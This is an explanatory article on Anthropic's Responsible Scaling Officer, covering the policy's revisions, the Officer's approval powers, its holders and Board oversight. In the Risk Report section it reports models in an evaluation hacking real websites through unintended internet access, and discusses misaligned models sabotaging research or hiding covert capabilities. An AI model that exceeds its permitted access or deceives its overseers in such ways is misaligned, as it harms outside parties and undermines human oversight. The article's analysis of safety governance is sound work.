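# Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer: the post and who has held it

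## What is the Responsible Scaling Officer, and why did Anthropic create the post?

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the Anthropic staff member responsible for carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, created the post in the first version of the policy, in September 2023. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, held it until October 2024, when Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the Chief Science Officer, took over.

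The post matters because its holder helps decide whether Anthropic may continue developing a powerful model or release it. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Officer together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough, and on any plans that depend on it. The Officer did not have that authority in 2023, when the written job was to make sure the company kept its promises and to tell the directors when it had not. Those promises were also much firmer than the current ones.

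### The policy in September 2023

Anthropic (2023) limited the first version of the policy to catastrophic risks. It defined these as devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model, that would not have happened without it. Other parts of the company's work covered bias, misinformation and privacy. The policy addressed the risk that people could deliberately use a model to do great harm, for instance to build a biological weapon, and the risk that a model could become able to act and spread on its own in ways that neither its developers nor its users intended.

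Nobody knew in 2023 when models would be capable of either, so the policy required Anthropic to have certain safeguards in place if a model reached a certain capability. The company took the general design from a framework that the researcher Paul Christiano was developing with ARC Evals (now called METR), a group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

The conditions were set out as AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, modeled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 was for systems that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model at that level might give some information useful to someone making a weapon, but the information would be too unreliable, or add too little to what a search engine finds, to raise the danger much. A model would count as ASL-3 if access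 to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded half the time on a list of tasks that tested for early signs that it could replicate itself.

Anthropic promised that before training an ASL-3 model, it would strengthen its security until criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely to be able to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. It would release an ASL-3 model only if leading experts spent dozens of hours on each dangerous topic trying to get seriously harmful help from it and failed. The company left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before first training an ASL-3 model.

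A model gains abilities while it trains, and good tests take a while to run, so a developer can cross a dangerous threshold before noticing. Anthropic therefore designed its tests to trigger early. It aimed for a sixfold margin in "effective compute", a measure of the computing power behind a model that also counts improvements in technique, and planned to test after every fourfold increase, as well as every three months. A model that narrowly avoided triggering one test could then grow fourfold in effective compute before the next and still be short of the real threshold.

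If the alarm went off before the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to stop training. It committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" and to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so. The policy left open the possibility of loosening these restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments. According to a footnote, catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose such a risk.

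### The founding clause

The policy is voluntary, so it depends on Anthropic to carry it out. Somebody had to make sure that the tests ran on time, that security work kept pace with training, and that the partners who distribute Claude accepted the same safety measures. The policy gives no separate reason for creating the Officer, but the post is one of eight "procedural commitments" meant to ensure that Anthropic puts the system into practice "in a transparent and trustworthy manner". The requirements for the models and their security are set out separately, in the safety levels.

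The seventh of the eight clauses covers the Officer, a designated member of staff responsible for ensuring that the company executes its commitments properly. Each quarter, the Officer reports on implementation to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, "explicitly noting any deficiencies in implementation". The Officer must report substantial failures to them sooner.

The clause does not name the Officer or specify who appoints them, and it gives them no explicit power to approve or stop a model. Elsewhere, the policy leaves most decisions to an unspecified "we". It is more specific about the worst case, in which a model has already gone far past a threshold during training, but there it names the chief executive and the chief information security officer to help decide whether to delete the weights.

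The only tool the text explicitly gives the Officer is a report. The power to halt a training run that broke the rules was perhaps implied, since an Officer without it could hardly ensure that anything was "executed properly". The report still mattered. Anthropic had promised a procedure for staff to report violations, but only by the time it reached ASL-3. Until then, the Officer's quarterly report was the policy's only regular way for the directors to learn that the company had broken its own rules.

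The Board, which receives that report, oversees Anthropic and its chief executive, as in any corporation. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means that its directors may weigh a stated public purpose (here, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit) against the financial interests of shareholders. Shareholders would normally elect all the directors, but Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted some of them to be accountable to someone else. The Trust, which also receives the report, is a body of trustees who elect a share of the Board. That share started at one director in five, rising to three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The Trust's appointees have since become a majority, as Anthropic announced when Vas Narasimhan, the head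 of the drug company Novartis, joined the Board. Anthropic states that the trustees hold no equity, receive pay only for their time, and choose new trustees themselves in consultation with the company. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing to sell shares to the public, keeps the Trust's majority. It also gives a company formed by the seven co-founders, who include both people to have served as Officer, 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors.

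### How the policy changed

The Board must approve any change to the policy, after consultation with the Trust. Anthropic revised the policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | First version; creates the post of Officer |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Makes ASLs sets of safeguards only, no longer also classes of model; adds Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports; expands the Officer's duties |
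| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programs; splits the threshold for automating AI research in two |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Drops protection against sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Complete rewrite; drops the general commitment to pause |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold, and that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it |
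| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Lets the Trust request outside review of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Revises the AI research threshold again; requires sharing of fully unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, where before all regular-clearance staff were to get them |

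Most of these changes are small, but version 2.0 was a substantial revision. It turned the three sentences about the Officer into a list of duties and organized decisions around two internal documents: the Capability Report, on what a model can do, and the Safeguards Report, on whether the protections are sufficient.

The same version weakened the promise to pause, but only in an easily missed footnote. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, note that Anthropic reserved the right there to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. The 2023 version had allowed anything similar only in an extreme emergency. Many people still read the commitment as binding, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic failed to correct them. The policy's wording encouraged this reading.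 As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

Version 3.0 removed that language. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) credited the old policy with some success in pushing the company to build better filters against weapons-related requests and in leading OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months. But the company had found the thresholds much blurrier than expected. Claude models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high either. Longer laboratory studies produced results only after more powerful models were available. Governments had moved slowly, and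 some of the safeguards that the higher levels seemed to require, such as security against the most capable state hackers, looked impossible for one company to achieve alone.

Anthropic's underlying argument is that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund report a further argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could cost the company a great deal of money or force it to pause.

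Version 3.0 replaced the general promise with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that the company grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. One goal was to get better at finding ways around its own filters against chemical and biological weapons than all the outside participants in its reward program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists this goal as completed in October 2026, ahead of its January 2027 target. Version 3.0 also requires a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the risks from Anthropic's models and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify them.

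Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could take over the work of its own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If rivals have such models and all of them can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it can too. Neither commitment applies in a close race with even one careless competitor, when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest.

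Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later came to view it more favorably. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have alarmed people in a way that a Risk Report disclosing high risk will not. They nonetheless prefer a company that is honest about its constraints to one that retains a promise it would not honor. That seems right, but it implies that the old promise was less reliable than it had appeared, which is why some people now trust the new ones less.

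Anthropic can still pause whenever it chooses, and it has done so. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

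The rewrite changed the Officer's work. In 2023 an Officer could check the company against a list, such as whether the tests had run after each fourfold increase or whether the ASL-3 security measures were in place before training continued. Now the Officer and the chief executive have to judge whether the argument in a Risk Report is good enough to go ahead on. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), for example, uses eight claims to argue that misaligned models (models with aims their developers did not intend) are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The first claim is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities.

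## What can the Officer decide?

In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy gave the Officer a say in approving models, shared with the chief executive. This was one of seven duties it listed for the Officer. Version 3.0 cut the list to six in February 2026, and version 3.4 repeats those six word for word.

| Duty | Change from version 2.0 to 3.0 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Propose updates to the policy | The wording no longer mentions the Board, which must still approve them | The July 2026 revision of the AI research threshold |
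| Approve decisions on models | Covers "development" where it had covered "training"; rests on risk assessments | Releasing a new Claude model |
| Review major contracts | Deployment partnerships become one example of such contracts, where before they were the only kind | A deal for a cloud company to offer Claude on its own platform |
| Oversee implementation and its resources | None | Making sure that security has enough staff |
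| Receive and address noncompliance reports | None | An employee reports that a promised safeguard is switched off |
| Promptly tell the Board about noncompliance that poses material risk | Removed from the Officer's list | The same report turns out to be true and serious |
| Interpret and apply the policy | None | Deciding whether a forecast is enough to meet a threshold |

The resources can be large. Version 2.0 expected ASL-3 security alone to occupy roughly 5–10% of employees.

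Version 2.0 gave the Officer a written duty to alert the Board, which the Officer could cite when bypassing the chief executive. Version 3.0 keeps a duty to alert the Board but assigns it to an unspecified "we", and it applies once Anthropic has found that a report is substantiated and that there is a material safety risk. The current policy does not forbid the Officer from going to the directors over the chief executive's objection, but no clause now requires it.

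The job description also became narrower. Version 2.0 of the policy made the Officer "responsible for reducing catastrophic risk", primarily through the policy itself. Since version 3.0, the Officer has been responsible for implementing it.

Version 2.0 also let the Officer make some decisions without the chief executive. The Officer could order a full assessment of a model that had not triggered one. If a model fell just short of a threshold, the Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase in effective compute until the ASL-3 measures were in place. Version 3.0 dropped the testing schedule these powers relied on and gave the Officer no equivalent powers.

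### From draft to decision

Under version 2.0, a new model first went through a quick check. It needed a full assessment if it had at least four times the effective compute of the last fully tested model, or if six months of other improvements had accumulated. In a full assessment, staff worked out how someone might use the model to cause a catastrophe. They tested it without its safety training, so that refusals could not hide its capabilities, and forecast how much it might improve before the next round of testing.

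The results went into a Capability Report, which had to include an argument that the model was far enough below each dangerous threshold. The chief executive and the Officer made the "ultimate determination" on whether the argument succeeded and decided any questions about release. Colleagues also criticized the report, mainly to improve later assessments. The two decision-makers were "likely" to ask for criticism before a decision only when the stakes were high.

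If the argument failed, Anthropic had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Staff wrote a Safeguards Report to show that the stronger protections were good enough, and the same two people judged it. If the protections were not ready, the two could approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers or moving its weights to an isolated network. If that was impossible, Anthropic had to withdraw the model or delete the weights, depending on which protection was missing.

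Version 2.0 required the chief executive and the Officer to tell the Board and the Trust of a decision to deploy, and to share the report and the feedback on it, "before moving forward". This gave both bodies a chance to object, though neither had a vote.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy replaces the two reports with the Risk Report. Internal experts assess the risks and write a draft. Colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually consults trusted outsiders too. The draft and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release based on it. They then "promptly" send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the Board and the Trust. The policy does not require them to wait for a response before acting.

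The decision-makers now routinely see criticism before they decide, which is an improvement on version 2. But it is less clear who the critics are, because Anthropic promised "separate internal reviewers" in version 3.0 and promises only to seek feedback internally in version 3.4.

Risk Reports also no longer coincide with releases, so Anthropic may release several models between reports. If a new model is significantly more capable than any whose risks Anthropic has already analyzed publicly, the company must publish an analysis of it. The policy does not explicitly require the Officer to approve that analysis or the Board to see it. The Officer still has a general duty to approve deployment decisions, but the policy sets out no procedure for this, and a procedure would be most useful for releases between reports.

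The policy also does not specify what happens if the chief executive and the Officer disagree. It seems to give each a veto, since both make the determination and the Officer must separately approve decisions on models. But it provides no tiebreak or appeal to the Board, and does not explicitly require that a dissent be recorded. Version 2.0 had a similar gap, since Anthropic would resolve ambiguous wording by following the judgment of the Officer "or" the chief executive. An Officer who refused to approve a release would probably need the directors' support to stop it.

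### When the Board and the Trust must approve

The chief executive and the Officer can approve a Risk Report by themselves unless marginal risk analysis "plays a major role" in a decision to go ahead. In that case, the Board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report.

If a Claude model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, but a rival's model already available to anyone could help just as much, Anthropic might argue that releasing its own model would add little danger. It would then have to compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors, explain how much the comparison influenced its assessment, describe the benefits of continuing, and report what it had done to warn the public and press for regulation.

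Under the exception, the Trust can veto a decision on Anthropic's models, which it cannot do in the ordinary procedure. The exception covers the argument that a company under commercial pressure would find most tempting, because the company can nearly always say that "others are doing it anyway". The weak point is the phrase "major role", since the policy does not say who decides whether a comparison with rivals was central to the argument or only supported it. Interpreting the policy is the Officer's job, so the Officer could end up deciding whether their own approval is sufficient.

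### ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had concluded that it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though it had not established that the model did. In one trial, people using Opus 4 wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about two and a half times as high as plans written by people with only the internet.

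A footnote in Version 2.0 had covered such a case. It noted that Anthropic might be unable to rule out a risk for a substantial period, even though the model was not demonstrably close to the threshold, and might choose to apply the safeguards anyway. Under the procedure, the chief executive and the Officer, by then Kaplan, had to judge that the argument for staying at ASL-2 had failed and that the new protections met the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic also had to check that the model did not need ASL-4.

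The protections included filters that screen conversations for weapons-related content, exemptions for vetted users, rewards for outsiders who found ways around the filters, and tighter security for the weights. The security standard had changed days earlier, when version 2.2 of the policy no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeated the filters than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it.

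That is a reasonable argument about biological weapons, but the timing is awkward because, under the policy, the chief executive and the Officer propose changes to a standard and then judge whether the company meets it. The only check between the two steps is the Board's approval of the change. Neither the policy's changelog nor Anthropic's updates page records the activation or Kaplan's part in it.

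### The August 2026 Risk Report

In August 2026 the chief executive and the Officer had to judge a much longer argument. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a 186-page document covering Anthropic's models as of July 15, including two it had not released. One, Model 2, was somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic intended it only for internal use. A model that does research inside the company could still sabotage work on its successors or speed it up beyond what anyone can supervise.

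Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low. The eight claims in its argument supported a rating of "very low", but it chose the higher rating to allow for uncertainty. On a test of how far a model could substitute for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that the report also found that AI progress had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2". The AI research threshold would come into play at a factor of 2.

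Citing the same document, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. The case for low misalignment risk partly assumes that Anthropic would notice a model misbehaving, which thezvi doubts. By thezvi's account, models in one evaluation had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only through a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI. A "low" rating can still be justified despite both failures if the models are not capable or inclined enough to exploit such gaps, but it then depends more on the models than on the safeguards.

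Under the policy, the chief executive and the Officer had to approve this assessment and any plans that followed from it. The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's report has sections on the review before internal deployment and on Claude's own review of the risk assessment. None of its headings refers to the decision by the chief executive and the Officer, or to any reservations they had.

### The AI research threshold and outside review

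The closest judgment in the August report concerned the AI research threshold, which has changed repeatedly. Under version 2.0, a model could cross it by fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet that test, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 dropped the test two weeks later.

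Version 3.4's threshold is met if Anthropic's models can replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automated research, and in a way that seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, and two years' progress in one would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9). Anthropic measures the doubling against both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models.

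Anthropic meets the threshold if it "observe[s] or expect[s]" this doubling, and in November 2026 it relied on expecting it. On November 2, the company said in an amendment to its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, it said in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. On November 10, it said in a second amendment that it had met the threshold, as Zinner reports, on the basis of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

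thezvi had predicted in August that a developer whose model technically crossed a threshold, but seemed harmless, would change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. Anthropic did neither here, and it acknowledged the crossing before its released models showed it. There are grounds for thinking it could have done so earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by July 15.

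The finding matters because Anthropic must obtain an outside review whenever a Risk Report both covers a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the AI research threshold) and is "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if the public version leaves out so much that a reader cannot meaningfully assess whether Anthropic's conclusions are right.

The Officer is one of four parties who can make that judgment, along with the chief executive, the Board and the Trust. The policy lists them with "or", so any one of them should be enough. This gives the Officer more power than in approving a report, where the chief executive must also agree. The Officer can trigger a review the chief executive does not want, but cannot prevent one that the Board or the Trust considers necessary.

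In a required review, the Trust must approve the choice of reviewer, who sees everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons and may publish anything that isn't confidential. By contrast, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under terms that let Anthropic veto publication, though it did not do so.

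It is unclear whether the November finding makes such a review compulsory. Under the policy, the threshold is crossed by a *model*, but Anthropic says that its expected pace of progress has crossed it and that its newest released model has not. Read strictly, the policy would not require outside review of a Risk Report covering only current models, though a looser reading would count the models driving the acceleration as having crossed the threshold. The Officer decides which reading applies. The strict one would defeat much of the purpose of a threshold that expected progress can meet.

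The case for calling the next Risk Report significantly redacted could be strong. Zinner notes that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from describing some material, including forecasts for future models, in its broader assessment of the company's research. If the next report relies on the same forecasts and Anthropic redacts them again, outsiders will have little way to check its main conclusion.

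Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement of the finding in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications" and would report further. Its next Risk Report is due by February 2027. The Trust could also settle the matter by requesting an outside review, which it may do regardless of how capable a model is or how heavily a report is redacted. It had not used that power for the August report.

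## Who has held the post, and what did each do in it?

Both people who have served as Officer already had another senior job at Anthropic. Sam McCandlish was Chief Technology Officer during his term, and Jared Kaplan was Chief Science Officer when he took over. Both came to AI from theoretical physics and worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic in 2021.

At OpenAI they led research on scaling laws, which showed that a language model's errors in predicting text fall along a smooth curve as computing power, data and model size increase. A lab can therefore forecast roughly how well a bigger model will predict text before training it. Anthropic's policy drew on the same idea when it scheduled tests by effective compute. But such a forecast does not show when a model will become able to help someone build a weapon, and this limitation caused problems in the policy's first year.

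### Sam McCandlish, September 2023 to October 2024

McCandlish seems to have first been publicly named in 2024, when an Anthropic employee explained on an online forum that anonymous noncompliance reports went to him by default. The company's first formal announcement to name him appears to be *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which also announced his replacement. It credits him with overseeing the policy's initial implementation but doesn't describe what he did.

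In May 2024, Anthropic advertised for a risk manager to help the Officer brief the executives and the Board on risks and safeguards, "to inform key governance and release decisions". This suggests that the Officer advised the people who made those decisions, which fits the 2023 text. The risk manager would also run "fire drills" to find weak points in the company's procedures.

By then staff could already report noncompliance anonymously, about a year before the policy required it.

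Most of the public evidence about McCandlish's term comes from Anthropic's first review of how well it had followed the policy, published in October 2024. Anthropic listed four shortfalls.

| What the 2023 policy required | What happened | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests every three months | The latest round finished three days late | Extended the interval to six months |
| Placeholder tasks to test a model's autonomy | Staff used different tasks without updating the policy | Stopped prescribing particular tests |
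| Testing techniques close to the company's best | Some tests left out basic techniques | Began tracking these gaps |
| A sixfold safety margin in effective compute | Staff had not explicitly designed the tests in one domain to establish it | Replaced the margin with informal estimates |

Anthropic concluded that all four posed "minimal risk to the safety of our models". That is easy to accept for the three-day delay, which staff used to improve the tests, but less clear for the change of tasks. Anthropic believed that the new tasks were better, and that only one reading of an ambiguous policy required an update. But updates needed the Board's approval, so on that reading staff had changed a safety test without it.

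The missing techniques included chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons step by step before answering, and best-of-N, in which testers have the model try several times and keep the best answer. People trying to misuse a model would use both, so a test without them can make the model look safer than it is. Anthropic thought the effect was probably small. Earlier that year, however, its staff had informally estimated a chance of about 30% that three more months of work on such techniques, with no further training, would take the model across the warning line for autonomous replication. They gave the same odds for crossing at least one of the lines for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had set those lines well below the point of real danger, and one employee who contributed to the estimates warned against placing much confidence in them. The models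 were probably still safe, but testing technique mattered more than the word "procedural" suggests.

The missing safety margin looks like the most serious of the four shortfalls. It was supposed to stop a model from crossing a dangerous threshold between tests. Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence, so staff had relied on observation and rough predictions. It argued that this was acceptable while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but that it might need proper predictions later. The announcement mentions the other three shortfalls but not this one, which is in the fuller list on the company's policy page.

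Anthropic concluded from the review that it needed a more flexible policy and a better way to track compliance. Loosening a rule after breaking it looks bad, though some of the rules had required measurements that nobody knew how to make. It would have been more reassuring if someone other than Anthropic had decided which rules had that problem.

### The handover and the Head of Responsible Scaling

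On October 15, 2024, in its post introducing version 2.0, Anthropic announced that Kaplan would replace McCandlish as Officer and that McCandlish would "continue to focus on his duties as Chief Technology Officer". The company gave no other reason. Version 2.0 had just expanded the job by giving the Officer a share in approving models, and McCandlish may not have had time for it. But Kaplan also had another senior job, so workload alone does not explain the choice.

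In the same announcement, Anthropic opened a position for a Head of Responsible Scaling to coordinate the many teams that had to carry out the policy. Some teams tested models for dangerous capabilities, while others built filters, protected the model weights, or studied whether models might have aims of their own.

The job advertisement, *Head of Responsible Scaling* (2024), offered $345,000 to $475,000 a year. The new head would lead the team responsible for capability tests, safeguards, policy drafting and risk management. The head would also deal with outside testers and governments, make "key recommendations to leadership" and take "critical decisions as needed".

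Under version 2.0, this probably meant that the head would organize the evidence and propose what to do, and the Officer and the chief executive would decide. The two jobs would overlap, since whoever designs the tests and drafts the recommendation strongly influences the decision. Anthropic does not seem to have explained which critical decisions the head could make alone, or whether the head could go to the Board if the Officer rejected a recommendation.

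Anthropic also does not seem to have announced who got the job. Three months later it hired Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, who had worked with METR in 2023 to develop and promote the idea of responsible scaling policies. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband to work on the company’s AI* that he was working under Kaplan on the policy and on planning for highly advanced AI. Anthropic gave his title only as "member of technical staff". According to his Berkman Klein Center profile page, *Holden Karnofsky*, his work focuses on the policy's design. That overlaps with the drafting part of the advertised job but does not show that he became the head.

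By January 2026 Anthropic was hiring for the team again. Its job listing, *Program Manager, Responsible Scaling Policy*, describes a group that sets goals for reducing risk, checks that work across the company follows the policy, and proposes revisions. The company wanted someone who would enjoy finding "the best balance" between reducing catastrophic risks and staying at the frontier of AI development. The listing also describes the policy as a set of forward-looking plans and continuing risk assessments, much as version 3.0 would a month later, so the team seems to have been working in the new way before that version was published.

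### Jared Kaplan, from October 2024

In December 2023, ten months before he became Officer, Kaplan publicly defended the policy in his *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, submitted to a US Senate forum on AI risk. He told the senators that current systems were not an imminent concern, but that spending on computing power for the largest models could still grow a lot, since training one cost far less than building the Hubble Space Telescope.

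Kaplan wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if Anthropic's models outgrew its ability to make them safe. This understated the policy, which explicitly committed Anthropic to pause. He presented the pause mainly as a commercial incentive to solve safety problems, since Anthropic would not be able to build a more powerful model until it had solved them. He hoped that if all the leading developers adopted similar rules, they would compete to be safe in a "race to the top". He also thought such policies could serve as a prototype for regulation.

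The same statement includes an early, partial case against pausing. Kaplan argued that the worst safety problems might appear only in models close to human ability, so researchers needed access to such models to study them. He described "a balancing act" in which safety work should not speed up the release of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers with systems far behind the frontier.

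As Officer, Kaplan publicly explained decisions made under the policy. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, he told TIME that someone might try to synthesize something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that the company's modeling suggested this might be possible. Anthropic's formal position was only that it could no longer rule out the risk. Kaplan's example made it easier to understand why the company would restrict a model over a risk it had not confirmed.

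### Kaplan's defense of version 3.0

In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, Kaplan again explained the decision to TIME. He argued that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models, and that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

His Senate statement helps explain why he might think so, since a company that stopped could no longer study the most capable models. Semafor noted that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently raised similar concerns, suggesting that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

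Anthropic already knew about competition in 2023, when its policy ruled out using other companies' risks as an excuse. But how much it could expect from everyone else had since changed. Some of Kaplan's hopes had come true. Williams and Freund note that companies' safety frameworks had become a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. But these laws did not amount to a general agreement to stop at a dangerous threshold, and without such an agreement, a company that paused would probably do so alone.

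One objection is that Anthropic gave up the promise before it had to keep it. In the current policy, Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears, where a careful developer pauses and the others carry on, "has not yet arisen". It could have kept the promise until then and learned whether a pause would persuade anyone to follow. But if it had waited until a valuable model was ready for release, nobody could have told whether it had changed its mind for good reasons or for money.

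Critics can also use Kaplan's earlier argument against him. He had told senators that the prospect of a pause would push Anthropic to solve safety problems, and version 3.0 removed most of that pressure. According to Semafor, a board member defended the new policy's flexible responses as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But Odysseus had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would want to steer toward the Sirens once he heard them, and a company racing its rivals has a similar reason to bind itself in advance.

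Anthropic replaced that pressure with the Frontier Safety Roadmap. By April 2026 the company had met two of the roadmap's goals by launching ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Both are useful, but a company can finish a report on schedule without knowing whether its next model is safe. The old rule at least made further training depend on an answer to that question, though it also gave Anthropic a reason to prefer a reassuring answer.

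Kaplan's argument is strongest against a long halt. A company that stopped training for two years might well lose the knowledge and influence that make its safety research useful. A delay of a few weeks to fix a known problem would do much less damage to either, and it would improve safety even if rivals did not delay. Kaplan could fairly reply that Anthropic later paused its general releases without a rule requiring it to, but the people who wanted a rule were worried about the times when the company would choose not to pause.

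### Who is the Officer now?

Kaplan is probably still the Officer in December 2026, though Anthropic last clearly confirmed that he held the post in its announcement of October 15, 2024. There is no sign of a successor. The policy page, as updated in May 2026, does not name the holder, and neither does the clause on the Officer in version 3.4 of the policy. That clause also does not require the company to announce a change.

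## Who checks the Officer, and how independent is the post?

The Officer answers to Anthropic's Board. The Trust elects most of the directors. The co-founders, who include both people who have served as Officer, control the election of the rest.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy commits the company to maintaining the post but has no rules on who appoints or removes the Officer, how long they serve or who sets their pay. Presumably the chief executive can replace the Officer like any other member of staff, unless the Board objects. That would weaken the requirement that both the chief executive and the Officer approve a Risk Report, since if the Officer refused, the chief executive could look for a more agreeable one.

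### What the Board and the Trust hear

The 2023 policy required the Officer to report to the Board and the Trust each quarter on implementation. Version 3.4 no longer requires this. The Board instead gets a quarterly update on noncompliance reports made by staff, which covers less because it leaves out problems that nobody has noticed or dared to report.

Some of the old content has moved into the Risk Reports, which go to both the Board and the Trust. Each report must discuss notable lapses or changes in safeguards since the last one, decisions since then to use new models inside the company, and any missed safety goals. If staff switched off a filter for a month, for example, the next report should disclose it. But the directors might not read about it for half a year, and the account would come from the people responsible for the lapse.

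The Trust also receives regular briefings on model training, tests, safeguards and risk analyses. Version 3.2 of the policy made these briefings compulsory in April 2026, but the policy does not specify how often they take place or who gives them. If the Officer gives them, the trustees depend for this information on the person they are supposed to be checking.

Anthropic also promises regular internal reviews of how it is implementing the policy and a review by an outside party about once a year. The outside review "will focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that the chief executive and the Officer approved a Risk Report and sent it to the Board, without asking whether they should have approved it. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish either review. The company's policy page, as updated in May 2026, includes an internal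 review from 2024 but no results from an outside review.

The Board has a safety and risk committee, which could question the Officer more closely than the full Board could. Its members are Vas Narasimhan of Novartis and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article on the company's share-sale filing. Narasimhan runs a company that must prove its products are safe, but neither man is an AI researcher.

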